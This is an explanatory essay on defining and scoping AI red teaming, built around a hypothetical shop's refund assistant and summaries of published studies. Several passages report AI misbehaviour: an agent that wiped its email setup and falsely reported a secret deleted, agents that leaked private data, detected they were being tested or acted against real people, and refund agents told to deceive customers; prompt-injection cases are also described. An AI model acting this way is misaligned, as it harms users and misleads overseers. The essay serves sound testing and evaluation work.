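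Which sense applies depends on whether the tester is playing someone malicious, not on the tester's own motives. NVIDIA summarises a study that lists five defining traits of red teaming for language models, including "limit-seeking" and "never malicious". The second trait doesn't rule out playing an attacker, since penetration testers do that without being malicious themselves.

The two senses also lead to different ways of judging success. Testers who play a thief succeed if they get the money, but a search for worst cases has no such built-in goal, so somebody has to decide which outputs are bad enough to count.

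### Adversarial Nibbler

Adversarial Nibbler, the public challenge to find innocent-looking prompts that produce unsafe images, contained both kinds of testing. Its first round ran from July to October 2023 (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024). A participant typed a prompt, saw up to 12 images from five generators, picked a harmful one and answered questions about it, including what method of attack they had used. Five professional raters then checked each submission, which earned a fifth of a point for each rater who judged the prompt safe and the image unsafe.

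Of the 214 people who tried at least one prompt, 88 submitted something, and one of them supplied about 37 percent of the 1,518 submissions. Participants marked half of the submissions as using "no concrete attack". Quaye and colleagues were looking for this kind of prompt, which they call "implicitly adversarial", where the model produces something unsafe for reasons that aren't obvious. One participant typed what anyone might have, asking for a slightly stubbed toe with "nothing gory" about it, and got a bloody picture because image generators usually ignore negation.

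Other participants seem to have acted deliberately. They asked for ketchup, red wine or red paint to get something that looked like blood, and a request for a sleeping horse in ketchup is unlikely to be innocent. Participants admitted to using coded language or symbols in 147 submissions, but at least three of the five raters saw them in 336. Nearly half of the prompts were rated "safe" by fewer than three raters, even though the contest rewarded safe-looking prompts.

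The best evidence of accidental harm comes from 657 submissions whose prompts both the raters and an automatic filter classified as safe. The raters judged 64 percent of the resulting images unsafe, which shows that innocent wording can produce a harmful image. The figure doesn't measure how often ordinary users would see one, because participants had already picked out the images they thought harmful.

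The challenge also showed that success is hard to judge without an adversary's aim to judge it against. Participants labelled 407 images as stereotyped or biased, and at least three raters agreed about only 3 of them. Quaye and colleagues suspect that people's backgrounds heavily influence what they see as a stereotype, and say their 14 raters were probably much less diverse than the participants.

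The organisers called the whole challenge red teaming. The label fits the people who disguised gore as ketchup, because they were in effect playing a user who wants forbidden pictures and has to get past a filter. The stubbed-toe prompt involved no such user. Prompts like it belong to a stress test, which in this case found faults that people imitating a determined rule-breaker could easily have missed.

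### Whether red teaming needs an attacker

Heidy Khlaaf would go further and rename most such work. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), written for the security firm Trail of Bits, she points out that a red team in cybersecurity tests whether an organisation can detect and respond to a staged attack, whereas AI developers had come to use the term for probing a language model for harmful outputs. She thinks they probably wanted boundary or stress testing.

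Her argument depends on the difference between security, which protects a system from its surroundings, and safety, which protects the surroundings from the system. A chatbot that gives dangerous advice is a safety problem even if nobody has attacked it, and safety engineers have their own methods for such problems. Developers who use security's vocabulary may also adopt its methods and overlook hazards that involve no attacker. Khlaaf would have them first define the conditions in which a system is meant to work (for the shop, perhaps refunds under $100, requested in English or Spanish) and then assess what could go wrong within and beyond those conditions. She also warns that misused terms give a false sense of assurance, a danger OpenAI also acknowledged that month in its GPT-4 system card.

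Many security practitioners share her view of the term. HackerOne's *AI Red Teaming Explained by AI Red Teamers* excludes tests of a model's safety or ethics "in isolation" and describes the goal as thinking like an attacker to affect a live system. HackerOne sells security testing, so it has an interest in the narrow definition.

Sinha and colleagues have better evidence, from a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about red teams in cybersecurity. They call the imitation of adversaries "the defining feature of red-teaming" and argue that real attackers don't care whether a weakness lies in the AI or in the ordinary software around it. None of the AI papers reported planning the rules of an engagement, scanning for weak points or exploiting conventional software, and none of the cybersecurity papers reported an attack on an AI component. If published work is typical, neither group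 has been imitating an attacker who takes the easiest way in, though companies may do more in private than they publish.

Sinha and colleagues also answer the objection that AI differs so much from other software that security's rules would hold the field back at a time of rapid change. They reply that even if the systems differ in kind, an attacker will still go for the weakest part, and a product made of individually secure parts can fail where the parts meet. This is a good answer for products that face attackers, but it doesn't help with a model that insults people who never attacked it.

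*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) is mainly concerned with that gap. It draws on interviews with 22 practitioners about the collections of test prompts they build and use. The paper argues that red teaming inherited security's view of harm as something hostile actors impose, which pushes aside harms that arise in everyday use. It cites research in which language models gave speakers of African American English less prestigious jobs and harsher criminal judgments than speakers of Standard American English. Developers who think of threats only as people trying to break the system have no reason to test for this bias.

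A defender of the narrow meaning could reply that the dialect research didn't need a red team. The researchers compared a model's responses to two dialects, which is a controlled evaluation, and calling it one doesn't weaken the finding. But such an evaluation is possible only after someone has thought of testing dialect. To find harms nobody has thought of, developers need people unlike themselves to explore the product. *Reality Check* (2025), a proposal for studying AI's real-world effects, recommends public red teaming for this purpose, because members of the public may reveal "off-label" uses and cultural or linguistic failures that experts don't anticipate. Majumdar and colleagues, who dislike the narrowing of red teaming to attack, want teams to ask together what they did, or failed to do, that could lead to failure in real conditions.

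These are strong reasons to pay for open-ended exploration, but much weaker reasons to call it red teaming. Khlaaf and Alvarado Garcia et al. agree that a search for attackers misses important harms. Khlaaf concludes that those harms need other methods with other names, while Alvarado Garcia et al. want red teaming itself to change. Khlaaf's solution serves the buyer better, because two names make it obvious when one of the two tests is missing.

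Practitioners haven't agreed on what counts as red teaming. CSET wrote in 2023 that attacking a model through prompts was closer to boundary or stress testing than to cybersecurity red teaming, but it wanted a shared definition covering both security and safety. Participants at its December 2024 workshop generally agreed that red teaming involves adversarial methods, though CSET noted in a footnote that some red teamers and researchers disagree.

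*When 'AI red teaming' becomes security theater*, an essay by a developer of testing tools at the company Giskard, takes a middle position. The developer thinks the executive order's controlled, cooperative exercise is closer to a penetration test, but doesn't mind calling it red teaming, since cybersecurity also borrowed that term from the military. The essay objects to suppliers who run a set of hostile prompts, produce a nice report and call it red teaming. The developer calls running such prompts "adversarial evaluation" and recommends it to everyone as a cheap first step. When a supplier claims to have red teamed a product, the essay advises asking what that means. If the supplier can't say which adversary it played, that suggests it didn't red team the product.

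### Simulating a capable adversary

The think tank IAPS, which asked NIST to include "adversary simulation" in its guidelines, wanted the broad term "red teaming" divided up. Ee, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2024), in *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems*, distinguish four activities that people call red teaming: stress testing by a company's own staff, stress testing by outside experts, large public contests, and adversary simulation. OpenAI hired 50 outside experts to test GPT-4, and each spent 10 to 40 hours on the model over several months, at about $100 an hour. The DEF CON contest drew about 2,200 people, who had 50 minutes each. Neither group had enough time to act like a patient, well-funded opponent.

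In an adversary simulation, skilled people pursue one malicious goal, and the organisers may match the team's skill, resources and persistence to those of a particular real-world actor. Ee and colleagues cite a RAND study of biological attacks as an example. Fourteen groups of three researchers played malicious actors, each working from one of four scenarios. Some groups had one of two language models, and others had only the internet. Eight specialists in security and biology then assessed the plans. The study needed internet-only groups because a frightening plan is little evidence about a model if people could have written it with a search engine.

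Ee and colleagues say this approach tests whether a dangerous answer would give an attacker a practical advantage, and can measure risk more accurately. But it is expensive, because a simulation may need a mixed group of specialists for weeks or months. They would therefore reserve it for threats that could plausibly end in catastrophe, and they doubt it is worth the cost for smaller risks or unintentional harms.

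The shop therefore doesn't need to imitate a foreign intelligence service. Its most likely thief has one account and a free evening, and a test by elite hackers could lead the shop to pay for defences against attacks this thief would never attempt. A powerful adversary isn't necessarily the most informative one, as the US missile defence programme recognised when it recruited young engineers to stand in for a poorly equipped opponent.

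### How instructions affect what red teams find

Organisers convey their idea of the adversary through the instructions they give testers. In November 2026, Michael Feffer, who led the 2024 comparison of six exercises, and a new group of colleagues published a study that measured how much instructions can matter. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) first reviewed 228 examples of AI red teaming, 38 manual and 190 automated. The instructions and the exercises around them varied in thirteen ways, including length, the testers' expertise, the time allowed and whether the instructions defined harm. The identity of the adversary isn't among the thirteen. Instructions for AI attackers often assigned a role, but one example, "expert red-teaming assistant", describes a tester's job, not what an attacker would want.

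They then ran an experiment with AI models as the attackers. They rewrote the instructions from five real exercises to name one of three kinds of harm (physical, psychological or to people's autonomy) at one of three levels of detail, which gave 45 sets of instructions. One attacking model wrote 100 prompts from each set, an automated method refined them, and the researchers used them against five target models. Another model judged the replies. Of the 22,500 attacks, 20,812 gave usable results.

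The kind of harm named in the instructions affected attack success nearly as much as the choice of target model. A typical change in the kind of harm multiplied the odds of a successful attack by about 1.24, and a typical change of target model by about 1.31. The level of detail had a smaller effect, with attacks succeeding 18.3 percent of the time when the instructions named a broad kind of harm, 16.1 percent at the middle level and 17.3 percent when they named a specific harm. More detail steadily lowered the rate for physical harm and harm to autonomy, but for psychological harm the most specific instructions produced the highest rate.

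Other features of the wording made a larger difference. Attacks succeeded 21.7 percent of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4 percent when they didn't. The rate was 15.1 percent when the instructions defined harm and 18.7 percent when they didn't. Other differences between the five original texts could explain both gaps, because each text either had the feature or lacked it. The main patterns reappeared when the researchers used a leading commercial model as the attacker and then as the target.

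Feffer and colleagues varied the harm and the wording but not the adversary, and they didn't test human red teamers, so their results can't show how much a team's findings would change if it played a disloyal employee instead of a dishonest customer. The choice probably matters, since much smaller changes to the text had measurable effects.

It helps to name the adversary before testing starts. Instructions are easy to rewrite, so a supplier who is free to revise the adversary halfway through could keep doing so until the success rate looked as alarming or reassuring as the supplier wanted. Feffer and colleagues consider a success rate uninterpretable without the instructions behind it, and they want organisers to disclose at least the main features of those instructions. A precise description of the adversary may lower the number of successes, as definitions of harm seem to have done, but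 five successes by the adversary a buyer is worried about are more useful to that buyer than fifty by an unspecified one.

### A one-sentence check

Before testing begins, the organisers should try to describe the adversary in one sentence that includes what the adversary wants. If they can't, they should call the work a stress test. The adversary's aim has to be one the system's owner would want to defeat. "A customer with poor English who wants a refund the shop owes them" clearly describes a person worth testing for, but that person isn't an adversary. This check can't show whether the testers will adapt to what they find, which red teaming also requires.

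The RAND study passes because it specifies an adversary, a group of three people who want to carry out a biological attack and have the internet and perhaps a language model to help them plan it. The description would be better if it also included their training and the time they had, but readers can already tell whose success or failure the results describe.

Microsoft's first round of testing on GPT-4 fails this test because the company's specialists made an open-ended search for risks, with no specific adversary. Ee and colleagues classify the work as in-house stress testing. In the second round, more than 50 specialists joined weekly sprints to find risks and rank them for the teams that would measure and reduce them. This round was better organised, but the account of it doesn't name an adversary either.

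## Second question: what is being protected?

A red team that plays the dishonest customer attacks the refund assistant to protect the shop's money. The shop owns both the assistant and the money, so it can decide how much risk to accept. Most security work is like this, and the target and the asset are often the same thing. For example, the red team in Eligible Receiver 97 broke into military networks so that the military could make those networks safer.

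AI safety testers often attack a model to protect people rather than the model itself. When they try to make a model help with a scam, they are trying to protect the scam's possible victims, who may never have used the model. Sinha and colleagues observe that red teams in cybersecurity mainly deal with harm to organisations, such as lost money or reputation, whereas AI also raises concerns about users' mental health and about people using a model to attack other computer systems. An organisation has less right to judge harm to other people than to judge its own losses.

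### Who decides what counts as a failure

If the asset is the shop's money, the refund policy can define what counts as a failure. Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, used policies this way to test customer-service agents at a simulated airline and shop. An attack succeeded only if the agent took a specific action that the policy prohibited, such as cancelling a ticket that the customer had no right to cancel. If the agent got confused and did nothing, the attack failed. To find the prohibited actions for the airline, the researchers gave 50 customer requests to an agent with no policy, compared its actions with the correct ones and checked the differences by hand. They found that 20 of the requests broke the rules.

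Attacks designed around the policy worked much better than general ones. A program that used the airline's rules to plan a deception succeeded in 70 percent of attempts. A well-known trick for getting round a model's safeguards succeeded in 35 percent, less than the 42.5 percent for a simulated customer who used no special tactics. The models are old, and 20 requests with four attempts each make a small sample. Still, a team that used only the general trick would have badly underestimated the danger to the airline.

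Customers have money at stake too, and a test designed to protect the shop may not protect them. In one condition of *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), the researchers told a refund agent that it would succeed only if the customer accepted store credit and never realised they could get a refund to their card. An agent that did this would pass a test of whether the shop loses cash, but a red team working for the customers would report it as a serious failure.

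*An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes a similar conflict. A company instructs its support agent never to say that a refund was denied, but to say that the request is with the finance department, although nobody has sent it there. An agent that obeys fails the task, because the benchmark puts honesty to customers above the wishes of the company that runs the agent. To fix the problem, the company would have to correct its own instructions.

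Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025), in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, would give the company more say by having red teams test a product against its own safety specification. They argue that no single definition of harm fits every product. A writing assistant for novelists may need to produce violent scenes that a maths tutor for children should refuse. With a specification, testers also know what they are trying to break and how to measure success. The weakness is that companies write the specifications, and Wang and colleagues note that a company may profit from an addictive product that harms vulnerable users. They therefore ask testers to look for gaps in the specification as well. They also concede that testing against company policies may miss risks to society, which researchers could study only by choosing and defending a standard of harm.

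Microsoft's AI red team works with the company's Office of Responsible AI to define categories of harmful content. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) explain in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* that failures in these categories are harder to judge than most security flaws. After one harmful reply, testers may not know how likely the prompt is to produce another, why it worked, or whether other people would call the reply harmful.

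Microsoft has since sought outside help. Its *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* announces gifts to 18 university labs on six continents and a network of specialists in particular languages, regions and technical fields, on the grounds that no internal team has all the necessary knowledge. More people will be able to point out failures, but Microsoft still decides whether to fix them.

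### Five boundaries for one refund assistant

The boundary of a test separates the parts that testers may attack or examine from the parts they must leave alone. In the table, the boundary starts at the model and moves outwards, with one failure that each test could reveal and one it would miss.

| Boundary | Visible failure | Hidden failure |
|---|---|---|
| Bare model | The model obeys an instruction hidden in a product description | The assistant pays the same refund twice; the test includes no refund tool |
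| Model with safeguards | A reworded request gets past the filter for fraudulent claims | The assistant shows one customer another's order; the test includes no customer records |
| Product with tools and data | The assistant sends store credit to an address that isn't on the account | The fraud desk ignores the alert |
| Developing organisation | An employee raises the $100 cap without anyone else's approval | Customers who write poor English give up on refunds they are owed |
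| Public | Those customers describe how the assistant turned them away | The software that opens customers' photographs has a security flaw |

The big advantage of testing the bare model is that the results may matter for every product built on it. But they are a poor guide to what any one product will do. The shop's safeguards may stop an attack that works on the bare model, and its tools may let a harmless-looking reply cost the shop money.

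*TACT-Bench* (2026) shows that the conversation alone may reveal little. It pairs an honest refund request with a dishonest one for the same customer, order and product. In the honest version, the customer wants the refund on a gift card already on file. In the dishonest version, the customer tries to have store credit sent to a new email address. The customer may be friendly and believable in both, so testers have to check where the money went. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes the same problem with data. An agent can answer politely while leaking information through one of its tools, and a test that covers only the answers will pass the agent.

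An agent with access to customer records can fail in other ways. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), a simulated refund agent generated a reminder to tell a customer that her request needed special review without revealing the shop's internal flags. Its reply then disclosed that the internal notes contained concerns about her past refund behaviour. The test could find this leak only because it gave the agent internal notes.

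When the boundary is drawn around the organisation, testers can also attack its people, offices and procedures. The organisation may be the shop that built the assistant or the company that trained the model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes specifications for elite red teaming matched to different attackers, from persistent groups without state backing to the best-funded nation states. A red team imitating one of those states might receive an insider's login, physical access to buildings and detailed knowledge of the systems. The shop doesn't need such an elaborate test, but it could give a tester an ordinary employee's login and see whether anyone notices when the tester changes the refund policy.

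The widest boundary includes people who have no contract with the shop and may not be its customers. Members of the public can report failures that the shop never thought to look for, although slow social harms require other methods.

A wider test can miss faults that a narrower one would find. The testers have more to cover in the same time, and one part of the system can hide a fault in another. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend testing safeguards separately as well as together. For example, if the $100 cap blocks every large fraudulent refund, the shop may not learn that its fraud filter is useless until somebody raises the cap.

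### Microsoft's case for testing whole products

Microsoft's red team has tested at several of these boundaries. By October 2024 it had conducted more than 80 operations covering over 100 products, some of them models and others applications built around models. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe each operation under five headings:

- **System:** the model or application under test.
- **Actor:** the person the team imitates, who may be hostile or an ordinary user.
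- **Tactics, techniques and procedures:** the stages of the attack, the methods used at each stage and the steps needed to repeat it.
- **Weakness:** the flaw that made the attack possible.
- **Impact:** the resulting damage.

Their worked example is an assistant that summarises a user's email. The actor is a scammer who sends a message containing hidden instructions, and the weakness is again the failure to separate instructions from data. The assistant then displays a malicious link, and the impact depends on what happens when the user clicks it. The link might steal data or install harmful software.

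Although impact comes last in the scheme, Bullwinkel and colleagues advise teams to start there and work backwards to the ways an adversary could cause it. This keeps testers from spending weeks on a clever attack that would do no damage. The shop would start with a loss of $5,000 in false refunds, then ask which parts of the assistant, the payment software and the fraud desk would have to fail for that to happen.

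The scheme has no separate heading for who is harmed. In the email example, the scammer attacks a company's product, but the user suffers the loss. Two of the paper's five case studies mention the affected user under "impact", one a scam victim and the other a person in distress, but another entry reads only "Generation of illegal content". A buyer who uses the scheme should add a heading for who is harmed.

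Bullwinkel and colleagues argue for testing the whole product because attackers can combine weaknesses in several parts of it. In one operation, the team discovered the names of a product's internal functions, got the product to write a script that used them, and ran the script to extract private user data. The same model can also be vulnerable to different attacks in different products, so an attack that works on the model alone may fail against the finished product. A team that ignores the databases and filters around the model will probably miss important flaws.

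One case study concerned a flaw outside the model, which testers could have missed if they had only questioned the model. The team examined an application that used generative AI to process videos and found that it relied on an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common program for handling video files. An attacker could upload a specially made file that caused the service to send requests to internal resources that should be closed to outsiders, and might then gain further privileges. The product's developers updated FFmpeg and moved it to an isolated environment with no network access.

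The examples show that serious flaws occur outside the model, but not how often. Microsoft's team chose which cases to publish, and a company with hundreds of applications has more reason than most to look beyond the model. The video case still matters, because outdated components are a familiar problem in ordinary software and adding AI to a product doesn't remove them.

### Agents that serve one person and talk to many

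Agents make the boundary harder to draw because they act for one person while dealing with others. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents email accounts, lasting memory, a chat server and the ability to run commands on their own virtual machines. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break the agents. The study excluded familiar model faults, such as invented facts, unless they affected the safety or security of real users.

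One agent managed the mailbox of a fictional man who had included his Social Security and bank account numbers in an email about a refund. The agent refused a direct request for the Social Security number, but disclosed it when a stranger asked for the contents of the emails. A test of the model's refusals would have counted the first reply as a success. To find the failure, testers needed a mailbox containing private information and a person who had no right to read it.

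In another case, a researcher who didn't own the agent asked it to keep a secret and then to delete the email containing the secret. The agent had no tool for deleting email, so after some discussion it wiped its local email setup and reported that the secret was gone. Its owner could no longer use the agent for email, and found the message still in the mailbox on the provider's website. Anyone who examined only the conversation would have believed the agent's report.

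Shapira and colleagues conclude that these agents lack a "stakeholder model", a reliable representation of who they serve, who they are dealing with and who else their actions may affect. Testers need to answer the same questions before they start. The owner wanted working email and the researcher wanted a secret kept, so an action that served one could fail the other.

Shapira and colleagues were looking for examples of failure, so their study can't show how common failures are. The agents had unusually broad permissions and buggy software. They did resist some attacks, including repeated requests to forge an email's sender. Better engineering would probably prevent some of the failures, but Shapira and colleagues think others will be harder to fix because they come from the lack of separation between instructions and data.

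*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) separates three nested levels: the model, the agent with its memory and tools, and the deployed system of agents, human operators and their organisation. Some effects appear only in the deployed system, which casts doubt on conclusions drawn from tests of the parts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that systems that behave safely in simple settings often fail in more complex ones, and says red teaming is particularly difficult when several agents interact. Sinha and colleagues note that proper controls can also make a secure system out of insecure parts, so a worrying result for a model doesn't prove that the shop's product is unsafe.

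### Red teaming a whole development process

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta distinguish "micro-level" red teaming, which examines a model, from "macro-level" red teaming, which covers seven stages in the life of an AI system: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement.

At inception, the team asks whether the problem needs AI and what the system must never be allowed to do. During design, it looks for ways users might game the system or come to rely on it too much. Later, it considers whether someone could corrupt the training data or a third-party software library, whether updates can fail safely, and whether anyone would notice a gradual decline in performance. At retirement, it looks for private data left in backups.

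Majumdar and colleagues want each level to inform the other. If a test showed that the model accepts almost any photograph of a damaged parcel as genuine, the shop could reconsider its decision to let the assistant approve damage claims. In the other direction, if the shop planned to open in Mexico, the model's testers would know to try Spanish.

Their framework is a proposal, and they acknowledge obstacles to using it. Departments would have to cooperate, security practices might not transfer well to AI, and nobody has yet built the tools to trace a weakness from one part of a system to another. The framework also mixes red teaming with ordinary good management. A tester who tries to corrupt the refund records is acting as an adversary, but a manager doesn't have to use a red team to ask whether the shop needs an AI assistant.

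Buyers should also be careful with the phrase "system-level". Majumdar and colleagues use "system red teaming" for work on the whole life cycle. Wang and colleagues use "system" to mean a product together with its monitoring, engineers, users and surroundings. In Microsoft's scheme, a "system" can be a single model. Three suppliers could offer the shop system-level red teaming and each mean something different, so the contract should list the parts the supplier will test.

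### Whether the boundary can be too wide

Once the boundary includes an organisation and the society around it, red teaming may seem to have no distinct technique, because interviews with staff, reviews of company policy and research on unemployment could all count. A buyer could not then tell from the term what the testers would do.

People who favour a wide boundary can reply that military red teams always tested plans and institutions. Majumdar and colleagues cite the unit that Israeli intelligence set up after the 1973 Yom Kippur War to challenge prevailing assumptions. The US Central Command team that questioned assumptions about Afghanistan and Syria belonged to the same tradition. The 2020 definition that OpenAI adopted also covered plans and organisations.

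Given the history, the objection doesn't hold for organisations. A red team can also attack an organisation in the narrower, adversarial sense, for example by playing a disloyal employee who tries to change the refund policy. The technique is the same whether the target is a procedure or a model, because the testers still pursue an adversary's aim and adapt when blocked.

Society differs from the institutions that military red teams worked for, which could open their plans to the team and act on its findings. Sinha and colleagues want the host organisation and the red team to agree on the scope, rules and legal protections before an exercise, but nobody can sign such an agreement for society as a whole. A red team can still try to protect the public, as long as it attacks something smaller whose owner has given permission.

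### Asset, owner and boundary

Before testing begins, the organisers should name the asset, its owner and the boundary of the test. The asset is what someone would lose if the attack succeeded, and the owner is whoever would lose it. The boundary should list the parts the testers may attack and any important parts they may not.

For the dishonest customer, the shop might write: "The asset is refund money, which the shop owns. The test includes the assistant, its instructions, the refund tool, the order records and the fraud desk, but not the payment company." If the shop is worried about its assistant cheating customers, the asset becomes the money owed to customers, which they own. The boundary could stay the same, but the shop could no longer decide alone how much loss is acceptable.

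"The model's safety" fails this check because it doesn't specify who could be harmed. A supplier who offers to test a model's safety should have to say whose safety they mean and whether the test includes the tools and data through which the model could harm those people.

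## Third and fourth questions: when and where is it done, and what for?

Once the online shop has chosen a dishonest customer as the adversary and the shop's refund money as the asset, it has to decide when the testers should start. In March, before anyone has added the $100 cap on refunds, they might take $5,000 from the assistant in an afternoon. In June, with the cap in place and the fraud desk at work, the same testers might get $60. The engineers could use the March result to decide which controls to build, and the managers could use the June result to decide whether to launch, but neither result would help much with the other decision.

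### Before or after the safeguards

A developer can give testers anything from a half-trained model to the product its customers use. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* compares four stages:

| What the testers get | What the results are good for | What the results leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased model without safeguards | Seeing early capabilities and planning further training | How the released product will behave |
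| Unreleased model with some safeguards, such as training to refuse | Improving refusals and planning filters | How the released product will behave |
| Unreleased model with safeguards in and around it | Testing the filters as well as the model | Possibly the staff and systems that enforce the rules and respond to incidents |
| Released product | Testing everything together, as users meet it | Any chance to fix a fault before users meet it |

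OpenAI warns that the raw model may not show the worst case, because a model without its later training is harder to use and generally doesn't show everything it could do. If biologists get poor answers from an early version, the next one may still give them good answers. Early results can also go out of date before anyone acts on them if the developer improves the model or adds safeguards.

Testing without safeguards shows how much depends on them. If the refund assistant loses $5,000 without the cap and $60 with it, the cap prevents nearly all of the loss, and the shop should be careful about who can change it.

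### Release, repetition and time limits

A developer that tests before release can fix a fault before it hurts a customer, but some faults appear only in use. In 2026, OpenAI let staff use a model designed to work alone for long periods, under monitoring and before anyone outside the company had it. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that OpenAI saw unwanted behaviour that its existing tests had missed. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures, improved the model and its monitoring, and then restored limited access. It concluded that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". OpenAI was assessing its own work, but a company has little reason to invent a failure of its own tests.

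The main argument for testing repeatedly is that an attacker can come back after every update, but repeated testing takes time and money. OpenAI's white paper describes its own form of red teaming as slow and expensive, and probably impractical at scale for organisations with fewer resources. The shop could save the full exercise for big changes, such as a new model or a higher refund cap. After small changes, it could rerun the attacks that worked last time. This rerun is a benchmark, which can show that an old vulnerability has returned but isn't designed to find new ones.

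If the test runs for a fixed period, the shop knows what it will pay and can compare this year's test with last year's. But testers who have two weeks will prefer attacks that work within two weeks. An open-ended exercise better represents a patient adversary, though its results are hard to interpret unless the testers record their hours, because a break-in that took three hours means something different from one that took three hundred.

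Some people want a minimum period instead of a maximum, so that developers can't cut testing short as a launch approaches. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that developers of the most capable models wait before using a new version internally for anything except safety testing. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, since some problems with more capable models take longer to surface. An outsider can easily verify how long a developer waited, but the developer could leave the model untested for most of that time.

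### Who knows, who tests and what they can reach

Secrecy matters when there are defenders to surprise, such as the shop's fraud desk. An AI agent may also notice signs that it is being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, put an open-source agent in a sandbox, a closed environment for running software safely. Despite the institute's initial countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed part of its research history. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, keeping the test date from the staff won't be enough.

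Inside testers can start early, when a developer may have legal or commercial reasons to keep outsiders away. OpenAI uses inside testers' first observations to suggest where outsiders should look. Outsiders bring knowledge the company lacks and have fewer conflicts of interest, but OpenAI points out that many have research or business interests of their own, and that early access to a model can give them an unfair advantage.

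How testers reach the model also affects what they find. They can send thousands of attempts automatically through a programming interface, or use the ordinary product and see what a customer would see. If the shop's testers succeed on attempt 4,000 through a programming interface, they have found a serious risk from attackers with software but a minor one from customers typing into a chat window.

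A realistic setting can be dangerous. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute gave agents internet access in a test of their hacking ability, because a real attacker would have it. In a few runs, the agents went beyond their task and took action against real people. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests until it had restricted internet access, begun monitoring runs live and reconsidered how it designed the tests. The shop has a milder version of this problem. If its testers use a dummy payment system, no money can go missing, but nobody will learn whether the bank would have stopped the payment.

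### One version under one set of conditions

The result depends on all these choices. Suppose the shop's red team has an attack success rate of 7 percent in June. In July the supplier updates the model, in August the shop lets the assistant change delivery addresses, and in September somebody raises the cap to $250. In October the 7 percent still describes the June assistant, which the shop no longer has.

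The result can change even when the model version stays the same. Evaluators usually limit how much computing an agent may use on a task, and AISI reports in *More compute, more capability* that raising the limit changes the agent's measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. An attacker who uses more computing than the testers did may therefore be able to do more with the model.

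Chance also affects the results. After OpenAI improved its monitoring of the long-running model, it replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged the cases they missed to be minor. But it cautioned that a replay won't always produce the same misbehaviour, partly because the model's behaviour is random and partly because the reconstruction is imperfect. A single replay without misbehaviour is therefore weak evidence that the problem has been fixed, and in general a test that finds no failure proves less than one that finds a failure.

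OpenAI's white paper suggests that a developer might disclose which versions were tested and when, the kinds of testing, the testers' backgrounds, and examples that influenced decisions. A buyer should also ask about the tools the model had, the limits on its computing, the number of attempts and the hours the testers worked.

### The usual order of the four activities

An impact assessment normally comes before the other three activities, because a plan is easiest to drop before anyone has built it. If the shop discovers in January that the assistant would treat customers badly when their English is poor, it can still decide to keep human staff on the refund desk.

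Evaluations, and benchmarks in particular, come next, as soon as there is something to run them on. They go before red teaming mainly because they are cheap. Suppose a benchmark costs $200 a run and a red team exercise costs $40,000. The shop could benchmark twenty trial versions of its assistant for $4,000. Red teaming all twenty would cost $800,000, and much of that would pay skilled people to find faults that standard questions could have caught. If the shop benchmarks all twenty and red teams only the two most promising, it spends $84,000 in total, and the testers can concentrate on faults the benchmark can't detect.

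An audit usually comes last because the auditor needs finished controls and some record of how they worked. An auditor who arrived in March would have no refund logs to check. After launch, at least part of the sequence starts again whenever the shop changes the assistant or uses it for something new.

Running benchmarks first makes sense only if a good benchmark exists. A new capability may not have one, so people have to explore it before anyone can write a test. OpenAI finds outside testers most useful in this situation. Its red teamers discovered that GPT-4 could encrypt and decrypt some text, and the company then built evaluations of whether one model could encode a message for another to read. Benchmarks can also give false reassurance, as Anthropic learned in 2022 when its crowdworkers easily broke models that had looked safer in its earlier tests. A good benchmark score is therefore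 a reason to direct the red team elsewhere rather than cancel it.

AI companies still divide the work in roughly this way. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), which deals with whether models act as their developers intend, describes using fixed tests for known risks, monitoring the model during training and use, and then stress-testing it through "adversarial auditing". Despite its name, this last activity is not necessarily an audit in the accounting sense.

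### Red teaming as "the last pass"

Red teaming comes late in this order for good reasons, but an organisation can leave it too late. For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it. Eleven described red teaming that began after the software was finished, and four described red teaming just before release. By then a serious finding meant expensive changes and a missed release date, so managers had a reason to hope for a weak attack.

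Some managers tried to restrain the red team. One contractor recalled that on the fifth day of a test the boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win, to avoid trouble later. Another said that when a team testing weather prediction software found a way to interrupt the system's main functions, which the defenders could not fix, the organisation's leaders were furious and ordered the team to stop. A tester of a virtual fitting room for clothes and make-up mentioned a running joke that the product director and the red team were always on opposite sides.

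The red teams were also in a weak position to resist. On one government project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers, and on another the red team was four part-time interns. Most companies gave testers no formal psychological support, although some testers spent their days labelling violent or pornographic material.

Several of Ren and colleagues' participants had a purpose that was easy to meet. A specialist testing a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them. An engineer at an online retailer said the company aimed to be the second least compliant in its industry because it expected regulators to go after the worst. When asked whom they were trying to protect, participants gave vague and inconsistent answers.

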